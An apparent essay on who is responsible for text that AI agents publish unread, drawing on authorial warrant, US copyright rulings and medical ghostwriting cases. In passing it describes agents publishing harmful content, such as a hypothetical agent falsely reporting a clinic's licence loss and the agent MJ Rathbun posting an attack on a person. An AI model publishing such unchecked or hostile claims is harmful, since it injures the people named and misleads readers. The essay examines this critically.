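Some mathematicians take a similar view of AI-generated proofs. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) reserves authorship for people who understand a result well enough to explain, defend and correct it, and would apply the same principle to public platforms that host AI-generated attempts.

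### Authorial warrant

In the most careful account of what such an author needs, Mirończuk proposes authorial warrant, the capacity to understand, justify and defend one's claims. Warrant applies to particular claims, so one article can contain claims that somebody can defend and claims that nobody can. The idea builds on Levy's suggestion that each author answer only for their own part.

Mirończuk denies that a model can have warrant, because he thinks it cannot understand or defend claims and is not the kind of agent that can bear responsibility. His first reason is open to dispute now that models can turn their own arguments into computer-checked proofs. His objection about responsibility does not depend on how capable the model is.

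Mirończuk considers disclosure rules inadequate because they record what a person used AI for without establishing whether that person can defend the result. In his example, a scholar could write "I used model X to suggest citations" after assessing every suggested source, or after accepting the list without opening any of them. In the first case, the model did a routine task. In the second, its output determined which evidence counted, which he calls cognitive delegation. He permits cognitive delegation if the person evaluates the output in a way that suits the task, such as by testing code or checking a source. The clinic's operator could publish the model's name, every instruction and a full log and still have no warrant for any of the claims in the text.

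Controlling the design of a text is not enough either. Mirończuk contrasts research with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's account of "distant writing", in which a person specifies a literary work, selects from a model's output and remains accountable for the result. This may suit a novel, whose author does not have to prove that the events happened. But an operator can design a news agent carefully and still not know whether a clinic has lost its licence. Final approval has the same weakness, because a person can approve a sentence without knowing what supports it.

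Mirończuk writes about scholars who use AI and sign the result, and he does not himself conclude that unread text has no author. But if a scholar who cannot defend a claim lacks the basis for responsible authorship, someone who has never seen the claim seems to lack it too. An awkward case is a researcher whose agent posts an accurate summary of her own vaccine trial while she is asleep. She could defend every sentence, but she does not yet know what the sentences say. The view therefore has to require that a person has examined the text and can defend it.

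A human byline does not guarantee that the people named can defend everything in the text. In May 2026, three editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial in which at least nine of the 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journals or authors. Retraction Watch reports that the publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the editors to verify the references and retracted the editorial in November because their responses did not address its concerns. The editors may have been able to defend their argument, but not those references, and readers could not have known this from the byline.

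*greCAPTCHA* (2026) asks how institutions can assess whether people understand a submitted manuscript well enough to take responsibility for it. Mirończuk suggests questioning them live, without a model's help, about their evidence, assumptions and methods. He acknowledges that nobody has yet validated this as a test of warrant. An article that an agent published overnight is an easier case, because nobody claims to have examined it.

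### Publishing and using unauthored text

Mirończuk's account suggests that a publisher should label unauthored text as such, though he does not discuss how to handle it. The label could read "An AI agent wrote this article. No person has checked it." This is more informative than the label the EU requires on unreviewed text, which discloses only that AI generated the text.

Mirończuk describes an experiment in which Niszczota and Conway asked 402 people in the US about a researcher who delegated part of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. Participants trusted the researcher less and expected less accurate work when a model had done it. They weren't told whether anyone had checked the output, so an AI label that omits this information may also reduce trust in researchers who do check.

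Readers should also give unauthored text less weight as testimony. When they cannot check a claim, they rely partly on the writer having had grounds for it. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how learning that AI generated a paper undermines the presumption that somebody engaged with it. It compares two identical papers, one produced without AI and the other entirely by AI. Any proof they contain is equally valid in both, but only the first paper gives readers reason to think that a person worked through it.

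Readers can give a text less weight without dismissing it entirely. People trust a thermometer without thinking it has an author, and they could trust an agent in the same way if somebody had measured how often its reports were right. A formal proof requires even less trust in whoever produced it. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) nevertheless considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even when a program has verified it. That standard is reasonable for mathematical understanding, but a proof's failure to meet it is no reason to doubt that the theorem is true.

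The third rule is not to cite unauthored text as a primary source for what it claims. A journalist who reads that the clinic lost its licence should consult the regulator's register and cite that. The student who cited Rachel So's paper would have needed to find the research behind it. Writers can still cite unauthored text for other purposes. Somebody writing about MJ Rathbun has to cite its post as evidence of what the agent published, and a mathematician who builds on an AI-generated idea should acknowledge where it came from, without relying on that text as proof. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement of principles for mathematicians, asks them to make an active effort to credit the sources behind a result and to admit when they cannot identify them.

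### Adopting an article after publication

Suppose a local health reporter finds the agent's article a week after it appeared. It makes three claims: inspectors visited the clinic in March, they criticised its record-keeping, and the clinic then lost its licence. The reporter thinks the story is worth keeping, and the site's owner agrees to let her take it over.

She reads the whole article and looks for evidence for each claim. The inspection report confirms the first two, but the regulator's register lists the licence as valid. She asks the clinic for its response, removes the false claim and adds a correction explaining what was wrong. She publishes the new version under a notice that an agent wrote the original and that she has checked and adopted this version. The notice gives her name, the date and a way to contact her. She saves a copy and makes sure the agent can no longer edit the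 page, because she has not adopted any later changes.

Asking another model whether the article was accurate would not have been enough, because its answer would have been her only justification. But she does not need to know how the agent found its story. She can defend the claims using the inspection report and the register, even though she cannot explain why the agent invented the loss of the licence. Adoption also does not apply to the past, so the original article had no author during the week it was online, and the clinic's complaint about that week is not against her.

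If she cannot find evidence for a claim, she can remove the claim or mark it as unchecked. Because each claim is warranted separately, she could adopt only part of the article, but readers would have to be able to tell which part.

An adopter can often find the reasons for a mathematical result in the proof itself, whereas the evidence for a news report is usually outside the report. Adopting a proof may still be demanding. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) would require anyone publishing an AI-derived proof to understand all of its arguments and provide an explanation written by a person. According to Scientific American, the researchers Ananth and Sahai did much of this before submitting a paper. A model had produced the construction and main ideas of their proof, which they refined and verified before taking responsibility for its claims. An outside mathematician could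 do the same for one of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts long after its release.

Some adopters might not qualify as authors under the journal rules. The reporter reviewed the article critically, approved a version and agreed to answer for it, which meets three of ICMJE's four criteria. Her research might count as the substantial contribution the remaining criterion requires. Someone who checked an accurate article and changed nothing would have a weaker case. On the authorless view, that person still becomes the author, though they should not take credit for writing the article.

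### Human authorship in copyright

US copyright law also treats some AI-generated works as having no author. In 2019, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as the picture's author and himself as the picture's owner. The Copyright Office refused because no human had created it.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal, concluding that the Copyright Act as a whole requires a human author. For example, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to the author's spouse and children, and joint authors must intend to combine their work. The court did not treat any one of these provisions as decisive, since a human author may have no children.

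The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That ended the case and left the refusal in place. The Court could still take up the question in a future case, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court declines to consider whether AI alone can create copyrighted* (2026).

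Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the system. The D.C. Circuit did not decide this, because he had not raised the argument before the Copyright Office, so the case leaves open when an agent's operator can own what it writes. The court noted that a person who "created, operated, or used" AI may be the author of a work, so a commentator in Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* expects the ruling to have little practical effect.

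The U.S. Copyright Office concludes in *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that AI output qualifies for protection only where a human has determined enough of its expressive elements, and that prompts alone do not meet this standard. The clinic's operator, who supplied only a subject, would probably own no copyright in the article and so could not use copyright to stop another site from reprinting the false report.

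Copyright depends on creative work on the text, while warrant depends on checking its claims. An editor could creatively rewrite an agent's article and own the copyright in the changes without knowing whether its claims were true, and a reporter could check every fact in an article, leave the wording alone and own no copyright in it. *Thaler* was a dispute about registering and owning a picture that had injured nobody, so the ruling does not determine who must answer for the harm when a text ineligible for copyright is defamatory.

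### Responsibility without an author

If unread text had no author, some operators could avoid responsibility for what their agents publish. MJ Rathbun's operator could have told Shambaugh that the attack had no author and offered their failure to read it as proof. Operators would also have a reason not to check drafts, since anyone who checked one would risk becoming its author. A company could run a thousand agents, put the same notice on every article and treat each false accusation as nobody's fault.

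Existing rules could make this evasion easier because they often assign responsibility to authors. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* places responsibility for correctness "exclusively with the human authors" when published research uses automated techniques. If a paper has no human authors, that rule makes nobody responsible. The clinic may be losing patients, and it needs someone to contact whether or not anybody understood the article.

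The reply is that a text can have a responsible party without having an author. Only someone who has read and understood the article can defend it. But a person who hasn't read it may still have to correct it or pay for the damage because they set the agent running or chose to publish its work, just as an employer can be liable for a driver's accident. If responsibility begins with publication, operators are responsible even if they refuse to read the text.

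Mirończuk would call a person's responsibility for a claim nominal if they did not understand the reasons behind it. That fairly describes an operator who promises to stand by an article they have not read, though the operator could still correct the page and pay damages.

OpenAI separated authorship from responsibility when it released ten AI-generated mathematical results in August 2026. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, it took responsibility for the proofs' correctness but declined to claim human authorship, saying this would misrepresent how they were produced. The comparison with the clinic is imperfect because OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and put the proofs into a form that a computer could check, while the clinic's operator did nothing comparable.

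Critics objected to the arrangement even though OpenAI had accepted responsibility. The blog post *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes an unnamed author of the Leiden Declaration, who called it "very clever and extremely political" to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. A reader replied that whoever takes the blame for a publication's faults should also get the credit for its merits. The suspicion is understandable, because a company that credits its own model is also advertising a product. The post adds that the ACM accepts only identifiable human beings as authors, so OpenAI would have to name some to publish these results in ACM journals. Still, the arrangement does not require OpenAI to pretend that a person devised the proofs.

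On this view, an author of record both promises to correct or withdraw an article and answers for its accuracy. The operator or publisher of an unread article can make that promise from the moment it appears, but nobody can answer for its accuracy until somebody has examined it. Naming the operator as "author" would suggest that somebody already had, so it would be more accurate to name them as the responsible party and leave the author's place empty. If the clinic then complained, the responsible party would have to find somebody to check the disputed claim and adopt a corrected version, or take the article down.

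## Can a name vouch for text its owner did not write? Evidence from medical ghostwriting

An operator's name on an article the operator has not read gives the clinic somebody to contact, but readers may also take it as a sign that the article is reliable. Medicine has a long history of using names this way. In the 1990s and 2000s, drug companies hired ghostwriters to draft journal articles and recruited doctors to sign them as guest authors, though the doctors had done too little of the work to qualify as authors. Lawsuits later forced companies to hand over drafts, invoices and emails, so outsiders can compare what the doctors did with what readers assumed they had done.

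### How a company produced a paper

The most detailed record concerns hormone therapy, which women take for symptoms of the menopause. More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued the drug company Wyeth over breast cancers that developed while they were taking its hormone pill Prempro. The journal *PLoS Medicine* and the *New York Times* persuaded the court to unseal about 1,500 documents. Fugh-Berman (2010), in *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, used them to reconstruct how Wyeth got its messages into journals. She had been a paid expert witness in the litigation. The process usually ran like this:

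1. Wyeth's marketing department and DesignWrite, a medical communications company, chose the messages they wanted doctors to read and planned papers around them.
2. A DesignWrite employee wrote a first draft, and Wyeth commented on it.
3. DesignWrite sent the version Wyeth had approved to a doctor it had recruited, and worked any comments from the doctor into a third draft.
4. DesignWrite helped to submit the paper and drafted replies to the journal's editors and reviewers.
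5. Once the paper was out, sales representatives delivered copies to other doctors.

In the company documents, "writer" meant the ghostwriter and "author" meant the person whose name would go on the paper. DesignWrite charged $25,000 for each of four reports on clinical trials, and $20,000, later $25,000, for each review article. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that Wyeth paid the doctors, but they gained a publication for very little work.

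The doctor's name was valuable because it let marketing pass as evidence. US law forbids companies to promote a drug for uses that regulators have not approved, but it does not treat journal articles as promotion. DesignWrite told Wyeth that doctors relied heavily on journals for credible information about products. Editors and reviewers trusted the name too. When one reviewer asked for a change to a sentence about hormones and breast cancer, a ghostwriter answered that the suggestion was "not justified". The reviewer would have assumed that the reply came from the doctor.

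### Wyeth's hormone-therapy papers

Sandra Leiblum, a co-author of a paper on sexuality after the menopause, seemed puzzled by the arrangement and asked whether she would be more of an "editor" than the main writer. DesignWrite had told her, "we become your postdocs!", and promised her complete editorial control. The professor in Hurshman and colleagues' example also relies on a postdoc to write, but she supplies the thesis and the structure, whereas DesignWrite offered the outline as well as the draft.

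Leiblum found many factual errors and too much emphasis on hormones in what DesignWrite sent her, and she agreed to be an author only after DesignWrite had made her numerous changes. Her name gave readers some assurance, because she treated signing as a reason to check the text. But the published article still linked the loss of oestrogen to lower self-esteem and diminished sexual desire, a passage Fugh-Berman includes among Wyeth's marketing messages. Leiblum was a conscientious reviewer, but somebody else had chosen the paper's subject and purpose.

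Wyeth generally accepted revisions that did not change its message. At a planning meeting in 2002, the company agreed to let one author shorten a paper on bone loss as long as it still presented hormone therapy as the most cost-effective way to prevent it. Another author tried unsuccessfully to credit the ghostwriter as a co-author. The planners also treated the names as interchangeable, moving one doctor from a scientific manuscript to a leaflet for patients. A Wyeth employee suggested reusing old papers by having new authors modify the ghostwriter's original draft, because Wyeth owned the draft.

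Some of the messages conflicted with the best evidence available. In 2000, Wyeth's planners picked a doctor to author a paper questioning whether progestins, one of the two kinds of hormone in Prempro, cause breast cancer. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, found that hormone therapy raised the risk of breast cancer and stroke and did not prevent heart disease. The paper appeared in 2003 and still described the evidence against progestins as inconsistent.

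Wyeth also paid about $413,000 for a meeting and a journal supplement on breast health. The supplement, which went to 128,000 physicians, acknowledged a grant from Wyeth and attributed the opinions to the authors, but did not mention that DesignWrite had drafted the articles. Fugh-Berman concludes that papers like these almost certainly contributed to millions of women using hormones they did not medically need. She cannot say how many prescriptions the papers caused, since doctors were also hearing from sales representatives and one another.

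### Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline, tested the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil, on adolescents with major depression. The results appeared in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* under the names of Martin Keller and 21 others, who concluded that the drug was safe and effective. *Industry-Sponsored Ghostwriting in Clinical Trial Reporting* (McHenry and Jureidini, 2008) argues from litigation documents that a ghostwriter produced the paper and that the company kept control of its message, although the named authors took part in revisions. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* (McHenry, 2010), the ghostwriter produced all the drafts, but the paper thanked her only for "editorial assistance".

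The named authors deny that the paper was ghostwritten, and GSK has said it reflects their honestly held views. McHenry and Jureidini both did paid work for a law firm involved in litigation over the drug. Other researchers have since checked the results, so readers do not have to decide whom to believe about the drafting.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial's data according to its original protocol. The trial had randomly assigned 275 adolescents to paroxetine, a placebo, or the older antidepressant imipramine for eight weeks. Scores on a standard depression scale fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 points with the placebo. The difference was not statistically significant and was well below the four points that the protocol set as clinically meaningful.

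The reanalysis found no errors in the company's figures for the main outcomes. The paper looked favourable because it reported four outcomes that the protocol did not include, and these were the only ones on which paroxetine did significantly better. An author who read every sentence of the manuscript but did not compare it with the protocol could have missed this.

The problem with side effects was even harder to see from the text. The 2001 paper reported suicidal or self-injuring behaviour in five patients on paroxetine, mostly under the label "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues counted 11, against one or two on placebo. They acknowledge that other reasonable classifications would give somewhat different totals. When they examined the original records of 93 patients, they also found side effects that the company had never copied into its listings.

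In 2012, GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle many civil and criminal charges, including an allegation that it had helped prepare and distribute a misleading article about the trial. The journal took no action against the paper until 30 September 2025, when it published an expression of concern, a notice warning readers that it was reviewing the article. By then, other publications had cited the paper 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

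The notice came about three weeks after a lawyer, George Murgatroyd, sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because Murgatroyd had not plausibly alleged that a journal article counts as a consumer good (Retraction Watch, *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*, 2026). The journal's review was still open then, about 25 years after publication. The paper listed 22 names, so readers had people to contact.

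### Merck's rofecoxib papers

Ross, Hill and colleagues (2008), in *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib*, examined about 250 court documents on Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx. All of the researchers had been paid consultants for people suing Merck. They found that Merck's scientists often prepared the reports of clinical trials, sometimes with a publishing company, and that Merck then recruited academics, who frequently appeared as first or second author. A draft about one trial in people with memory problems listed the first author as "External author?"

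Merck's marketing staff planned review articles and paid outside companies to write them. An academic then signed each article, often as the only author and for a fee. Ross and colleagues found that 22 of 24 published trial reports disclosed Merck's funding, but only half of 72 review articles disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or a payment to the author. Merck acknowledged using outside writers but disputed the claim that the named authors had done little of the research or analysis.

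In the same issue of *JAMA*, Psaty and Kronmal compared Merck's internal analyses with two published papers on rofecoxib in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. By April 2001, Merck had counted 34 deaths among patients taking the drug and 12 in a placebo group of about the same size. The papers described rofecoxib as well tolerated and included no statistical test of the difference in deaths.

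Merck withdrew rofecoxib in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and in 2007 agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims from patients. Both came before the analysis of who had written the papers. Lacasse and Leo cite a judgement that ghostwritten articles on the drug probably contributed to lasting injuries and deaths by misinforming doctors and patients about its risks. That is plausible, but nobody can separate the effect of the false bylines from the effect of leaving deaths out of the articles, which would have misled readers whoever was named as the author.

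### The retracted glyphosate review

Ghostwriting extended beyond drug companies. In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* concluding that glyphosate, the weedkiller in Monsanto's Roundup, posed no health risk to people. In a 2015 email, a Monsanto employee proposed saving money on another paper by having the company write it while outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way, according to California Insider.

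The journal retracted the review in November 2025. Its co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, wrote that the review relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies and ignored other long-term research available at the time, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*. Nestle (2026) lists further grounds, including possible undisclosed payments and uncertainty about which parts Monsanto employees had written. About 25 years after the review was published, van den Berg tried to contact Williams, the only one of the three authors still alive, and received no reply.

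*Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) calls for the journal to reverse the retraction. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that glyphosate is safe when used as directed. That could be true even if the review was ghostwritten, since the retraction concerns how far readers can trust the paper. The US Environmental Protection Agency told The New Lede that its next assessment of glyphosate would not rely on the paper (*Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025).

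### How common the practice was

These cases came to light through lawsuits, so we can learn little from them about how often ghostwriting happened. *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2007) instead started with trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. It identified 44 published trials that companies had initiated and compared each protocol with the published paper. It counted a ghost author whenever someone who had written the protocol, analysed the statistics or written the manuscript was not named anywhere in the paper, including the acknowledgements.

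*Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals* (Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues, 2011) instead surveyed corresponding authors whose articles appeared in six leading medical journals in 2008. It asked about both ghost authors and honorary authors, its term for guest authors. A later survey of social scientists, *And the credit goes to …*, asked who had done which tasks on a paper and applied the ICMJE criteria to the answers.

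| Study | Articles | Ghost authors | Guest or honorary authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gøtzsche and colleagues | 44 company-initiated trials | 75% | Not measured |
| Wislar and colleagues | Research, reviews and editorials in six medical journals | 8% | 18% |
| *And the credit goes to …* | About 1,880 social science papers | 3% | 43% |

Wislar and colleagues found a ghost author in 8% of articles, which is the figure to compare with the Danish 75%. The 21% usually quoted from their study also includes articles with only an honorary author, so it understates the gap.

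Much of the gap comes from differences in what the two teams counted and which articles they sampled. In 31 of the 33 Danish trials with ghost authors, those ghost authors included statisticians. Leaving out a company statistician conceals who analysed the data, but it is not ghostwriting, so the study does not establish that ghostwriters drafted three-quarters of these articles. All 44 trials also came from companies, whereas the journal survey included editorials and academic research with no company involved.

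The surveys probably miss some cases as well, because they rely on corresponding authors to report them. A corresponding author who is a guest has an obvious reason not to say so, and may not know who did the statistics. Gøtzsche and colleagues used documents instead of self-reports, but these rarely named the people who wrote the manuscripts, so the researchers suspected that they had missed some ghost authors. When they also counted people whom a paper had thanked but should have listed as authors, the rate rose to 91%.

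Recent figures for company-sponsored papers are scarce. *A portrait of commissioned literature* (2026) describes the existing estimates as old and hard to compare. One of them, based on a list that emerged in a lawsuit involving Pfizer, suggested that communications companies had managed between 18% and 40% of the articles about the antidepressant Zoloft. Guest authorship is easier to study. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* (Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues, 2024) reviewed surveys and found that it remains widespread.

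### Acknowledgements and contribution statements

Many journals and editors' associations now allow professional writers to work on a paper without becoming authors, as long as the paper acknowledges them. The rule is sensible because a good writer can make a researcher's work clearer. But companies were slower to follow it than journals were to adopt it. Only four of the 44 Danish trial reports acknowledged a medical writer, and by 2007 only six drug companies had endorsed the industry's own guidelines on good publication practice.

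An acknowledgement can also mislead. The Study 329 paper credited its writer with "editorial assistance", although she had produced every draft. Langdon-Neuner (2008) argues in *Medical Ghost-Writing* that acknowledgement alone cannot solve the problem, and that journals would also have to address how authors word acknowledgements and whether they had access to the raw data. She edited a journal for medical writers, so she had no professional reason to play down the value of crediting them.

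Contribution statements go further by listing what each author did. Only one of the 44 Danish reports had one, but they have since become common. The statement in the reanalysis of Study 329 identifies who negotiated with GSK for the data, who analysed the drug's benefits and who analysed its harms, and it names Jureidini as guarantor. A reader with a question about suicidal behaviour can tell whom to ask, which was not possible with the original paper.

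The evidence that such measures reduced ghostwriting is thin. An earlier survey, which used the same questions on articles from 1996, found ghost or honorary authors in 29% of them, compared with 21% in 2008. The fall in ghost authorship, from about 11% to 8%, was statistically significant, but honorary authorship barely changed. The first survey also included three smaller journals, while the second covered only leading ones, which may have had stricter editors. Neither survey was designed to test whether a particular rule had worked.

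A contribution statement also depends on the honesty of the people who fill it in. Many guest authors had already falsely confirmed in writing that they met the authorship criteria.

### Suing guest authors for fraud

In *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting*, the law professors Stern and Lemmens (2011) proposed making the false confirmation itself the basis of a lawsuit. They observed that journals, universities and medical licensing bodies had failed to impose effective sanctions, and they could find no public punishment of the established academics linked to ghostwritten papers. They thought each institution had reasons to hold back. Journals earn money from selling reprints to drug companies. Universities are reluctant to accuse successful staff, and an inquiry might expose the heads of laboratories who routinely put their names on their juniors' work.

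Stern and Lemmens argue that guest authors commit fraud when they sign a form falsely claiming to have done the work. The guest author gains a publication, the journal prints the paper because of that claim, and subscribers pay for an article that breaks the journal's rules. Stern and Lemmens suggest that readers bring a class action under RICO, a US law against racketeering that allows triple damages, when somebody has signed two or more such papers for the same product. If a subscription costs $100 and covers 100 articles, each subscriber has lost about $1 on a ghostwritten one. The total across all subscribers could still be large enough to frighten an academic.

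They propose a separate remedy for companies that rely on ghostwritten papers in court. In 1926, the Hartford-Empire company wrote an article praising its own method of moulding glass and had William Clarke, the president of a glassworkers' union, publish it under his name. Hartford used the article to obtain a patent and later to win an appeal against a competitor. The US Supreme Court overturned the result in 1944, reasoning that "Truth needs no disguise" and that whether the article was true was therefore beside the point.

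No court appears to have held a guest author liable on Stern and Lemmens's theory. A follow-up the next year, *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts*, noted that little had changed despite a decade of complaints. The dismissal of Murgatroyd's suit involved a different law, but it suggests that readers may struggle to persuade a judge that a bad article has injured them as customers. The largest payments came from the drug companies GSK and Merck, over the promotion of drugs and harm to patients, while the doctors on the bylines mostly kept their publications.

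### How an operator differs from a guest author

An operator who signs an agent's article without reading it has done even less than most guest authors. Doctors working with DesignWrite at least received a draft and could refuse to sign it, as Leiblum threatened to do. But the operator has more control. A guest author usually controlled neither the data nor the draft, whereas an operator can stop the agent, edit the page and keep a log of what the agent did. The operator is in effect both the sponsor and the guest author, so the operator's name is more useful to someone who wants a correction, but it is no better as evidence that the article is true.

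Ghostwriters can testify, unlike agents, whose accounts of their own reasons may be invented. DesignWrite employees gave sworn evidence about who had written what. But testimony mattered less in these cases than one might expect. Clarke refused to admit the truth about the glass article when Hartford's competitor questioned him, and it emerged only nine years later, from Hartford's files. The Monsanto email and the drafts of the hormone papers were also written records. An agent's log could be just as useful if somebody can compel the operator to produce it.

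The sponsors also had a motive to deceive that many operators lack. The clinic's operator gains nothing from a false report about its licence. An honest operator's agent is therefore less likely to slant every article the same way. Its mistakes may be easier to admit, but they may also be harder to anticipate. A doctor who knew that Wyeth had paid for a paper could at least be suspicious of its claims about hormones, but a reader has no similar clue about which sentence an agent got wrong. Some operators do have something to sell, and for them the comparison with Wyeth is close. DesignWrite's fees put some limit on how many papers a company could commission, whereas an agent can produce another article for very little.

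However, the failures in medicine did not depend entirely on bad motives. Even if GSK is right that the people who signed Study 329 sincerely believed it, Study 329 reported fewer than half of the suicidal or self-injuring patients whom the reanalysis identified. An operator's sincerity would not protect the clinic any better.

Open labelling makes the biggest difference. Ghostwriting deceives readers by hiding the writer, so a prominent notice that an agent wrote the article removes that deception and much of the case for treating the signature as fraud. But if the notice only reads "Written by an AI agent" above the operator's name, readers still don't know what the signature means. Unless the notice also states that no person has checked the article, the name gives it credibility that nobody has earned. Vague wording such as "AI-assisted" would mislead readers as "editorial assistance"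 did, because it could describe an article whose spelling an agent corrected or one that an agent researched, wrote and published.

Experience in medicine also suggests that publishing a name achieves little unless somebody can make the named person act. The journal that published the Study 329 paper had the authors' names from the start but waited 24 years to warn its readers.

Requiring operators to read their agents' articles before signing would help, but reading alone would not have revealed the hardest errors to catch in these papers. The evidence was in a trial protocol, patients' records and an internal count of deaths. The clinic article has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because a reader could not tell from the text that its sentence about the lost licence is false.

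## What a guarantor must be able to do

The team that reanalysed Study 329 found side effects that were missing from the paper because it could open patients' records, which readers could not. Anyone who vouches for a text needs this kind of access. Medical journals already have a role for such a person, the guarantor, who accepts responsibility for a whole work, and their rules define the role fairly precisely.

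### The proposal to replace authors

Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, proposed the role of guarantor in 1997 with Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel. In *When Authorship Fails*, they argued that authorship suited papers by one person but not papers by many people with specialised jobs. Readers could not tell from a list of names who had done what, which obscured credit and, even more, responsibility.

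They wanted journals to drop the word "author" and instead list contributors and describe what each had done. The list would include everyone who had added usefully to the work, even people who would previously only have been thanked. The contributors would meet to agree on the descriptions and the size of each contribution, and those who had done the most would be listed first.

Some contributors would also act as guarantors. *Authorship is dying* (Richard Smith, 1997) quotes the definition of guarantors as people who have contributed substantially and have also taken extra steps to protect "the integrity of the entire project". They run and supervise the work, double-check it, and must be prepared to answer for every part of the manuscript before and after publication.

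Smith, then editor of the *BMJ*, supported having a guarantor because in too many cases of fraudulent research nobody had accepted responsibility. But he doubted that a guarantor must double-check everything, which may be impossible in a study that combines molecular biology, statistics and economics. He also asked whether the guarantor had to have contributed much. The guarantor could be the person who hired the researchers, in a role "akin to ministerial responsibility", the convention that a government minister answers for a department's mistakes without having made them. An agent's operator could fill this role much more easily than the one Rennie, Yank and Emanuel described, because their guarantor has checked the work.

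### What journals require now

Journals adopted parts of the proposal but kept authors. *The Lancet* began publishing lists of contributions in 1997 without naming guarantors, while the *BMJ* offered both to researchers who wanted them. *Authorship and contributorship*, the current policy of the publisher BMJ, still puts authors at the top of a paper and requires them to meet all four ICMJE criteria. A statement at the end describes who did what and must name a guarantor. The guarantor is someone who accepts full responsibility for the finished work, the conduct of the study, or both, and who "had access to the data, and controlled the decision to publish".

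*JAMA* requires at least one author of a research report to state that they had full access to all the data and take responsibility for the integrity of the data and the accuracy of the analysis. Because this is a single declaration, nobody can accept the responsibility without also claiming the access. In an older form, the *Authorship Responsibility, Conflicts of Interest and Funding, and Copyright Transfer/Publishing Agreement*, *JAMA* asked every author to take public responsibility for part or all of the content.

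In January 2026, ICMJE added a rule on authors' access to data. All authors should be able to review the data behind the results. When academics work with a company or other non-academic body, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. Contracts for sponsored research should explicitly provide for access, and editors may ask which authors had access.

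Between them, these rules require a guarantor to have four abilities:

1. Access to the material behind the text, so that they can check it against something other than itself.
2. Power over the decision to publish.
3. Enough competence in the subject to judge the work.
4. Availability after publication to deal with questions and complaints.

### The Surgisphere retractions

In May 2020, two leading medical journals published studies of COVID-19 patients that used data from Surgisphere, a small company in Chicago. Its founder, Sapan Desai, was an author of both studies. The first appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) on 1 May and examined heart disease and blood-pressure drugs in 8,910 patients at 169 hospitals.

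The second, *Hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (Mehra, Desai and colleagues, 2020), appeared in *The Lancet* on 22 May and covered 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. Of those who took the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on its own, 18.0% died in hospital, compared with 9.3% of patients who took none of the drugs under study. The risk of death was about a third higher after adjustment for differences such as age and severity of illness. The World Health Organization paused recruitment to the hydroxychloroquine part of its own trial.

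More than 100 clinicians and scientists soon signed an open letter calling for independent validation of the data, according to CIDRAP's *Authors retract controversial hydroxychloroquine study*. On 29 May, the paper's authors issued a correction that moved one hospital from Australasia to Asia and replaced a table in the appendix. They said the findings had not changed.

Desai's three co-authors, Mandeep Mehra, Frank Ruschitzka and Amit Patel, also commissioned outside reviewers to examine the database and repeat the analysis. Desai agreed to the review, but Surgisphere would not transfer the full dataset, its client contracts or the full report of an audit of its systems, saying that this would breach client agreements and confidentiality requirements. The reviewers withdrew. On 4 June, 13 days after publication, Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) wrote in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine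 or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* that they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources".

*NEJM* retracted the other paper the same day. In *Retraction*, Mehra, Desai and colleagues (2020) explained that not all of them had been able to see the raw data and that no outside auditor could get it either. All five authors signed, including Desai, whose name is missing from the *Lancet* retraction (TCTMD, *COVID-19 Upset*).

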